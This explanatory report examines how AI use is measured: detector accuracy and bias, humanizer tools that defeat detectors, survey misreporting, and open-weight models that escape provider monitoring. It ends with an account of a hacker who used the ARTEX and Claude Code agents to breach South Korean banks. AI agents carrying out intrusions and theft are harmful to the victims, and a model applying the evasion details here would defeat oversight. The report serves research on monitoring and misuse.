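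Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are entirely AI-written and another 200 are human drafts that AI has polished. A detector catches 97% of the first group and 45% of the second, and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 700, so it flags 194 essays in total. A researcher who corrects for the false flags but assumes that the detector catches 97% of all essays involving AI will estimate that 19% of essays involved AI, when the true figure is 30%.

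*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detection depends on the kind of AI help used. The researchers took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, from 2013–15 and 2023–25. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each: a rewrite based only on the abstract, a rewrite with the full article for reference, and a new abstract written from the article alone. They then put every version through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors.

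| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| AI rewrite using the article | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

*Share of texts flagged. The years are those of the original papers.*

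An author who used AI to improve the wording of their own abstract was therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who generated the whole abstract and ran it through the humanizer. The AI's edits went beyond correcting grammar, though, because Gemini was instructed to make the text sound better and more human-like.

Flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts but only 2% of chemistry ones, which Karr and colleagues take as a sign that detectors perform unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 abstracts in any field, so greater use of AI in theology seems at least as likely an explanation.

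The humanizer result also conflicts with Jabarian and Imas's finding that Pangram still caught most text altered by a different humanizer, StealthGPT. Both findings can be right, since the tools and the versions of Pangram were different, but a catch rate measured with one humanizer may not apply to another.

AI editing also leaves different traces from AI writing. Shan and colleagues compared about 273,000 AI-edited texts with their human originals. Editing increased the variety of words only slightly and made their distribution less even, whereas fully AI-written text was higher in both variety and evenness. A detector trained only on fully AI-written text may therefore rely on the wrong signs in AI-edited text.

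Researchers also have no consistent definition of what a detector should count as AI-generated text, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. The term can include a translation, a paraphrase or an essay from a one-line prompt. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how much AI changed a text instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. It multiplies the extent of the editing by its intensity to get an overall score. Heavy editing of a tenth of a text and light editing of all of it could give the same overall score, so the method also scores each word. The overall score fell when people edited AI text but barely changed when they edited human text.

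### Searching government documents

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, over 3,068 public documents from four US and six Chinese sources. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Pangram splits each document into sections and reports the share it classifies as AI-written. That share was close to zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 it averaged 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the US ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI use.

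Two of the strongest Chinese results came from the internet regulator, which averaged 13%, and the science ministry, at 11%. In the United States, the army journal *Military Review* averaged 10%, while the White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing. The *Military Review* result is interesting because the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI projects. But serving officers and outside researchers write most of the journal's essays, so it may reflect their personal habits more than army policy.

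The 2021 baseline is good evidence that false positives did not cause the increase. It doesn't show how much AI text Pangram missed, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works on Chinese text. The margins of error, 2–12% for China and 1–11% for the United States, overlap almost completely, so the study cannot show which government uses AI more. Some samples were also tiny, such as the five documents from the White House science office in 2026.

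Pangram's maker partly funded the study and would benefit if governments or researchers adopted its product for monitoring. Atkinson and O'Bryan chose Pangram partly because of independent tests, including the one by Jabarian and Imas. They recommend checking the same sources every month and using any changes to decide where to look more closely, not to accuse whoever wrote a particular document.

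### Measuring AI use in admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses a better way to measure false positives. It covers 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. The essays from the first three years were almost certainly written without ChatGPT, which came out one day before the 2022 deadline.

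| Rule for counting an applicant as an AI user | Wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram labels an essay "AI" | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| GPTZero labels an essay "AI" with high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| Pangram labels an essay "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |
| GPTZero labels an essay "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |

*One flagged essay is enough to count an applicant.*

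False positives accumulate when an applicant submits several essays. In 2022, GPTZero's stricter rule wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays but 1.4% of applicants, about the rate expected if each of five essays had an independent chance of being flagged. Removing headers, essay questions and leftover formatting changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the assignment question, may therefore get a less reliable result.

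The program banned AI writing, so the 56% figure is strong evidence of widespread rule-breaking. If the false positive rate has not changed since 2022, false positives account for less than one percentage point of that figure. But the rate might have risen if people now write more like the chatbots they use. Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI users the detector missed. If it caught 90% of AI users, the true share would be about 62%, and if it caught 70%, about 80%.

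### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence of bias. The researchers tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL English exam, taken from a Chinese forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to 12%, so AI help made the essays look more human. The likely cause was low perplexity, because people writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words.

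The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Newer tests have mostly not found the same bias:

- Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others.
- Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested three kinds of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias. Non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than native pupils' essays, because mistakes made the words harder to predict.
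- Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*.

But a detector without a gap can still be inaccurate. The simplest one in the Czech study wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as AI-written.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) are more pessimistic in *Style as a Confound*. They tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional human editing. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT were wrongly flagged as AI-written. Human editing raised this rate from 25% to 32% for one detector and lowered it from 17% to 8% for another. The study did not test commercial detectors or compare native with non-native authors, and one of the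 researchers works for the company that supplied the manuscripts.

These studies disagree partly because they tested different detectors. Some older or free ones are clearly unsafe to use on non-native writing, while the main commercial ones probably have no large bias on essay-length English. Even those could be unfair to non-native writers, who have more reason to ask AI to polish their English. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that detectors flagged 75–85% of a set of dermatology letters after AI had polished them, whatever the writers' language background. A university that allows polishing but investigates every flag could therefore investigate non-native students more often.

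### What published text cannot reveal

A detector can find AI use only if that use produces text that outsiders can read. If an official asks a model to summarise 500 pages, compare three policies and criticise a plan, then writes the final memo alone, a detector will probably find nothing. The same is true when a company uses AI to analyse sales or a military planner uses it to compare supply routes. Programming is one of the largest uses of AI, but most of the code stays on private systems, and detectors trained on prose are not designed for code.

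Published text can also mislead readers about who used AI. A press officer or contractor may have used AI to write an announcement about a policy that a minister developed without it. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that their results may reveal more about how officials produce documents than about how senior policymakers use AI. The absence of AI writing on a ministry's website is therefore very weak evidence that the ministry doesn't use AI.

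### Can a detector name the model?

Models have recognisable styles, and Geng and Poibeau cite several studies suggesting that classifiers can use them to tell models apart. The Czech study provides indirect evidence. Its simplest detector, trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, missed only 1% of text from the closely related GPT-4o mini but 27% of text from Meta's Llama. So s can fall when people switch to a model the detector has not learned to recognise.

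Identifying the model behind a real document is harder. The writer may have used a model missing from the classifier's list, told the model to imitate someone, or edited the text. Distillation could also make one company's model write like another's. Atkinson and O'Bryan say the most important improvement their method needs is to identify models reliably, because that could show whether a government uses foreign or domestic AI. Even correctly identifying the model would not always reveal the provider, since many companies, or the government itself, can run the same open-weight model.

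## What do surveys reveal?

Surveys depend on people's willingness to answer rather than on evidence such as provider records, network traffic, chips or AI-written text. Researchers can therefore use them to reach people who use several services, buy access from a reseller or run a model on their own computer, and to ask what they wanted the AI for. But they usually have no way to check the answers.

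### Why published rates differ

Estimates of AI use at work in the United States differ by a factor of four, even when they describe roughly the same few months:

| Who answered | What they were asked about | When | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | AI "in producing goods or services" | Autumn 2025 | About 10% |
| Firms | AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
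| Firms, counted in proportion to their workforce | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | About 41% |

The first three rows come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to 17% when the bureau changed its question in November 2025. Few firms can have started using AI in the weeks around the change. Most of the increase came from firms that already used it for marketing, finance or administration, uses that the old question left out. Joining the old and new series would therefore overstate the growth in AI use.

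Even the new Census question may miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey names eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that pattern to US data from early 2025 and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice what the new Census question found. A list of specific technologies may remind managers of uses they forget when answering one general question.

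People also disagree about what counts as use. The old Census question gave voice recognition as an example of AI, so a firm with an automated phone menu could truthfully say yes. A firm whose accounting software uses AI to sort invoices might say no because nobody there thinks of it as AI. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, asks whether a business that needs AI to make its product and one that only automates customer service both "use" AI. None of the questions in the table is specifically about advanced models. Adding a question about the model would help only if people knew which one they were using. Moonshot's customers, for example, would have answered Kimi in good faith when they were using Claude.

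Survey results also depend on the period covered. The old Census question asked about the previous two weeks. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* quotes a supplementary question about the previous six months, which picks up more occasional users. The Census Bureau put that question only to firms that already used generative AI, so the results are shares of those firms, not of all firms.

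### Firms, workers and households

Surveys of firms and of workers would give different results even if everyone answered accurately. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of employees work for a firm that does, and about 30% of employees use it themselves.

Large US firms are more likely than smaller ones to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. This is why weighting firms by number of employees raises the national figure in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) from 18% to 32%.

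The worker figure of 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, as Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same workers, it would be below 32%, because not everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. More than a fifth of the workers who said they use AI, or at least 9% of all workers, must therefore work for an employer that says it doesn't use AI or for one outside the Census survey, such as a government office. Some of them may be using AI without telling their manager.

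*Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots* summarises *The Hill*'s report on a February 2026 survey in which only 51% of parents thought their child used chatbots. A larger share of teenagers said they used them, and more than a quarter of parents were unsure. A household survey that relies on one adult to answer for everyone will therefore miss some users.

### The University of Chicago study

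People may also hide their own use. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) notes that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says some education surveys find that 40% of people use AI, while others find 80%. Differences between the groups surveyed might explain part of this gap, but Imas suspected social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make us look good.

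Researchers asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates whether they used AI, which systems they used and on how many days a week, and then asked about their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The most common answer for a student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

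Ling and colleagues then asked a separate group of undergraduates to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the group had 98 students, some of whom said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought students feared expulsion. Imas concludes that the true share is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of actual use to check against.

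The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the second group was also guessing about other students. One member of that group proposed the opposite theory, that a few heavy users lead everyone else to assume most students use AI. The Hechinger Report points out that students have long overestimated how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex.

The wording of the peer question creates another difficulty. According to the University of Chicago's account, the 60% and 90% figures should be estimates of the same quantity, which is true if students estimated what percentage of their peers use AI. But The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas talks about "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, then the average student uses it, and every well-informed respondent should say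 so. The gap could then exist even if everyone told the truth. The answers about days per week are harder to explain this way.

### Which error is bigger?

Other colleges asked students to estimate a percentage, which avoids that difficulty. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that Middlebury College students estimated, on average, that 64.5% of their peers used AI regularly, while 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. A Dartmouth College study cited in the same paper also found a small gap for using AI to explain difficult concepts: 66.4% of students said they often did this, and students thought 72.3% of their peers did. The gap was much larger for drafting essays, which 17.0% said they often used AI to do, while students thought 63.4% of their peers did.

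The large gap for essays fits both theories, because students have more reason to hide that they use AI to draft essays but may also find it easier to believe that other people cheat. Interviews support the idea that shame plays some part. Most of the 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) described hiding AI use from classmates and instructors, for instance by closing tabs or dimming the screen. But students who hide AI use in person may still admit it in an anonymous survey.

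Paying people for accurate guesses doesn't reliably show how much others use AI either. In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) offered German university students and teachers bonuses for correctly predicting how much the other group used AI. Both groups guessed higher than the use the other group reported. If those students and teachers understated their own use, some of the guesses may have been right.

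The best test would compare each person's answers with a record of what they did.

### When researchers have the logs

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) came close to this test. The experiment involved 211 Middlebury undergraduates, some of whom were given a ChatGPT account and allowed to use AI while learning about a topic and writing an essay. The researchers then compared the students' answers with the account's logs. The two were fairly close on overall use, which access to AI raised by 66 percentage points according to the logs and 61 according to the students. The students' answers about what they used AI for were less accurate.

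| What students used AI for | Students' own answers | ChatGPT logs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

*Share of students with access to AI.*

Students reported about four-fifths of their AI use for explanations but only three-fifths of their use for drafting and editing, although all of it was allowed. An AI model sorted the logged conversations by purpose, so its mistakes could account for some of the difference.

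If Dartmouth students understated drafting by the same proportion, the true share would be about 29%, less than half of the 63% they estimated for their peers. They may have understated it more, since the Middlebury students had permission. But for the 63% estimate to be right, nearly three-quarters of the students who often drafted essays with AI must have denied it. Dartmouth students probably both understated their own use and overestimated their peers' use, but for essays the overestimate looks larger.

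People can also misreport their own AI use unintentionally. In Cheng, Lam and colleagues' *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people ranked the ways they used AI for personal questions, then ran their chat histories through a tool that labelled about 140,000 messages. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent use. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked AI what to think or do, and overestimate how often they asked it to help them work something out. Afterwards, 92% agreed that the tool's report was accurate, though people may accept an authoritative-looking chart too readily. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them.

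Surveys sometimes overstate AI use. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers in Sierra Leone reported more AI use than their chatbot logs showed. The logs can also mislead, because 40% of the teachers said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. A colleague who borrowed a phone would report using AI, but the log would attribute that use to the phone's owner. Imas adds that workers whose employers encourage AI might exaggerate their use.

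### Questions that hide the answer

Researchers have two well-known ways to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour without learning what any one person did.

In a list experiment, the researcher divides people into two groups at random. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and says only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have handed in AI-written work against the rules". If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second's is 1.45, the estimated share of rule-breakers is:

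1.45 − 1.20 = 0.25, or 25%

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 students in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in their counts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 directly would reduce it to less than 3 points, but more of them might lie.

In the randomized response technique, each student tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes regardless. Suppose 350 of 1,000 students say no. They should all be among the roughly 500 who got heads, so about 150 of those 500, or 30%, are rule-breakers. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession or the result of the coin.

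In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that almost three times as many had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. A German study cited in *Generative AI in Higher Education* used a method designed to reduce social desirability bias and estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without declaring it.

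A higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that could check each person's answer against independent evidence. It found only two such tests of list experiments, and in both the method was less accurate than direct questions. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the reports of evasion from the list experiment were false, compared with 5% of those from direct questions. The list task probably confused respondents. But when asked directly, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it.

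Randomized response also performed poorly in many of the studies, partly because honest people dislike giving a false confession. If 50 innocent students in the example got tails but said no anyway, the estimate would fall from 30% to 20%. If more than 150 did so, it would be below zero. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fewer than 23% of participants trusted the technique to keep them anonymous, although most said they understood it. Neither method helps when people don't want to admit something to themselves.

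### What surveys can and cannot measure

Surveys are most useful for comparisons in which the errors stay roughly the same. A trend is fairly trustworthy if the question wording doesn't change, although a rise may partly reflect people becoming less ashamed to admit using AI. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found that 84% of students at one university said they used generative AI at least weekly in spring 2026. That is well above the 60% in Chicago who said about a year earlier that they used it at all. Differences between the campuses, a real increase in use and less shame about admitting it could all have contributed to the gap.

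Large differences between groups are also informative. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts Census data up to August 2026, shows use rising from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. It would take a lot of misreporting to produce a gap that large. Smaller differences need more caution, particularly when one group has more to lose by admitting use. Surveys can also show broadly what people use AI for across all services, whereas each provider study covers only one company's services. The Middlebury logs suggest that the ranking of purposes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

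Deliberate misuse is much harder to measure, because criminals lie and because false reports of a rare behavior can outnumber true ones (the base-rate problem). If 1 person in 10,000 uses AI to plan a crime, a survey of 5,000 people would include, on average, half of one such person. If 1 in 200 of the others ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, the survey would also include about 25 false confessions.

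Careless answers can be far more common than that in online surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment on people who use AI to fill in surveys, asked participants whether they had done so. On Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, nobody said yes. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said yes, and the researchers suspect that some of them chose options at random.

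Randomized response, which uses a coin toss to hide individual answers, would be too imprecise to solve the problem. With 5,000 respondents, its margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points, while the rate in this example is only 0.01%.

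## What stays visible when people run models themselves?

Using an open-weight model can leave as many records as using ChatGPT, or almost none, depending on whose computer it runs on. "Running a model yourself" can mean several arrangements, and only some of them prevent others from observing the user.

### Three ways to use an open-weight model

The easiest way to run an open-weight model is to pay a hosting company, which loads the weights onto its own servers and sells access through an API. The host receives every request in readable form, bills an account and can close it, as Anthropic or OpenAI can. The model's developer usually learns nothing about the host's customers. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens in OpenRouter's data by late 2025, and those data come entirely from hosted use.

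Bans work less well for models that anyone can download, because a person who loses an account with one host can switch to a competitor that serves the same model, or download it. No single host can track that person from one company to the next. With Claude, Anthropic can try to block each route a banned user finds back to the model.

A user can also install the model on machines rented from a cloud company. The company normally doesn't receive the prompts, but it may still hear about misuse from a victim. If an agent on a rented machine attacks a bank, the attack comes from the cloud company's internet address, so the bank can complain to the company. Investigators can then ask about the account that rented the machine, although the name on it may be false.

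Running a model locally can still leave records. Many programs save conversations on the user's disk, a company that runs a model for its staff may log every prompt, and police who seize a computer may find both the model and its history. But to find these records, an observer has to know which computer to look at.

People have good reasons to run models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists private hosting, the freedom to adapt a model, and a dependable system that no provider can change or withdraw. Local use is not suspicious in itself, because the privacy that benefits a criminal also benefits a hospital that keeps patient records off other companies' servers. The institute also explains that monitoring, misuse classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which developers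 permanently lose when they publish the weights.

### How far behind the best models they are

The lack of monitoring matters more because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model's score, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

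The lag changes with the date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days when measured 29 days later. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison made after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can train a model for a test whose questions they have seen. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

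The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models from half a year earlier. In July, AISI had measured a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on short tasks that each require a particular skill, and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

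| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Overall index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

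AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected bank.

In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, has now done so, at least on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 represents the best closed models of June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. Anyone who relies on providers to catch AI-assisted hackers can therefore expect that, within roughly half a year, hackers will be able to get each new ability from a model they can run without a provider's supervision.

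Developers can delay this a little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity.

Payments are unlikely to expose a hacker who uses these models. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A bill for $1.19 would not stand out in a host's accounts. A model with 30 billion active parameters could process the same number of tokens in about 17 hours on one rented data-centre chip.

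### What fits on a home computer

The leading open-weight models are much too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even if someone compressed each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights would need:

3 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,500 gigabytes

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 47 cards. At the same compression, one card can hold at most 64 billion parameters. The practical limit is lower because the card also needs memory for the text it is processing.

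Models small enough to run on one graphics card can still be useful. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. The best models have improved quickly since then, so that estimate may no longer hold.

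One forecast implies a longer lag. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, and called that estimate conservative. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If Osman is right, those abilities will reach a gaming card about two years after they first appeared in closed models, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

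An organisation can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hardware, with no outside company receiving its prompts. The forty-seven gaming cards needed would cost less than $120,000 at the 2025 price, though a ministry or large company would more likely buy proper servers. Individuals who want a model that good usually have to use a host or rent machines, and either choice leaves a record of an account.

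### What a download count measures

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. Its download counts are the closest thing to a public record of adoption, and two studies have analysed them in detail. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows well-known language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers every kind of model on the site, including image generators. The research team for the second study, which includes several Hugging Face employees, had access to the site's internal records.

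| | *The ATOM Report* | *Economies of Open Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 1,500 language models | 851,000 models of all kinds |
| Period | November 2023 to March 2026 | June 2020 to August 2025 |
| What counts as a download | Any request for the model's files | At most one per user per day |
| Correction for automatic downloads | Removes unusual spikes, but only up to July 2025 | In many results, ignores models more than a year old |
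| Total | 2.04 billion | 2.2 billion |

The total depends heavily on the counting rule. If a company's testing system fetches the same model 1,000 times in a day, that can add 1,000 downloads to Lambert and Brand's total but only one to Longpre and colleagues'. Automated tests can also inflate the totals for old models. Whenever the developers of a popular program for running AI models test their code, the program automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. This is why Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads from a model's first year.

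Both studies found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones by 2025. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026 and American models 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Longpre and colleagues found a smaller lead among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, with 17.1% of downloads going to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. Individuals with no listed affiliation had the largest share, at 33.8%.

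These figures show where the developers are, not the users. When a German engineer downloads Qwen, China's total goes up.

Growth rates may also be unreliable. The download total in *The ATOM Report* rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, but Lambert and Brand stopped removing unusual spikes partway through that year, so some of the increase may come from that change. They also give a figure of more than 3 billion downloads for the same models and period, perhaps because it includes downloads they had filtered out of the total.

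Even an accurate download count is a poor measure of how much people use a model. Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads. Automatic systems made 9,000 of them, 999 people tried the model once, and one hosting company uses its copy to answer 10 million requests a day. That company accounts for nearly all the use but only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this problem and add that people can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. They argue that the broad trends are still right because all the available usage data show similar patterns.

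That is reasonable for the rise of Chinese models, but downloads and hosted use can rank individual developers differently. Qwen has far more downloads than DeepSeek, largely because people and automatic systems often download its small models. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek led the open-weight models in January 2026, with 31% of their tokens. Downloads alone would therefore badly understate DeepSeek's share of hosted use.

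Download data contain one clue about local inference. Among models published in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. This group repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, an app for running AI on a personal computer. The mlx-community group, which does the same for Apple computers, had 2.6%. People who download these versions probably intend to run them locally, but the count does not show how often they do so, or why.

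A download is almost useless as a lead against a particular person. Models from nine leading developers were downloaded about 225 million times in February 2026. Hugging Face must be able to tell its users apart to some extent, since Longpre and colleagues could count one download per user per day. But anyone with the files can copy them to a friend's computer or another website, and Hugging Face would have no record of that.

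### The South Korean bank hacks

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole data. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) names Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank among those breached. The hacker got into one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the attacks targeted at least nine banks.

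On 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had identified two of the hacker's servers. One, in Hong Kong, was the hacker's main base. The other ran ARTEX, an open-source AI agent from China meant for penetration testing, in which security specialists look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission.

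The hacker had left folders where anyone could open them. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says the folders held ARTEX's settings and the saved histories of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. From these files, CrowdStrike learned that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the hacker probably accessed through a reseller.

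So this was hosted use, not local inference. The reseller could have recorded the requests, and so could DeepSeek, unless the reseller ran the model on its own servers. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of these companies alerted anyone.

Accounts differ on Claude's role. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) says the hacker used ARTEX and Claude to help steal the data, while AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names Claude Code as the second tool. Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's Claude models, but people can connect it to others. CrowdStrike found that the hacker ran some Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny points out that nobody has said which model ran the rest.

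Anthropic's servers would not have received a request that went to GLM-5.3. The files could therefore mention Claude throughout even if no Claude model helped with the attack. Claude may have helped in some sessions, but only Anthropic or a fuller release of the files could show whether it did.

The files also contained clues to who the hacker was. In one session, the hacker asked for a security researcher's CV that gave an age of 26 and a degree from South China University of Technology in Guangdong. News reports then described the suspect as possibly a 26-year-old from Guangdong. But the CV could belong to a friend or be partly invented, and The Korea Times reports that the hacker's identity remains unconfirmed.

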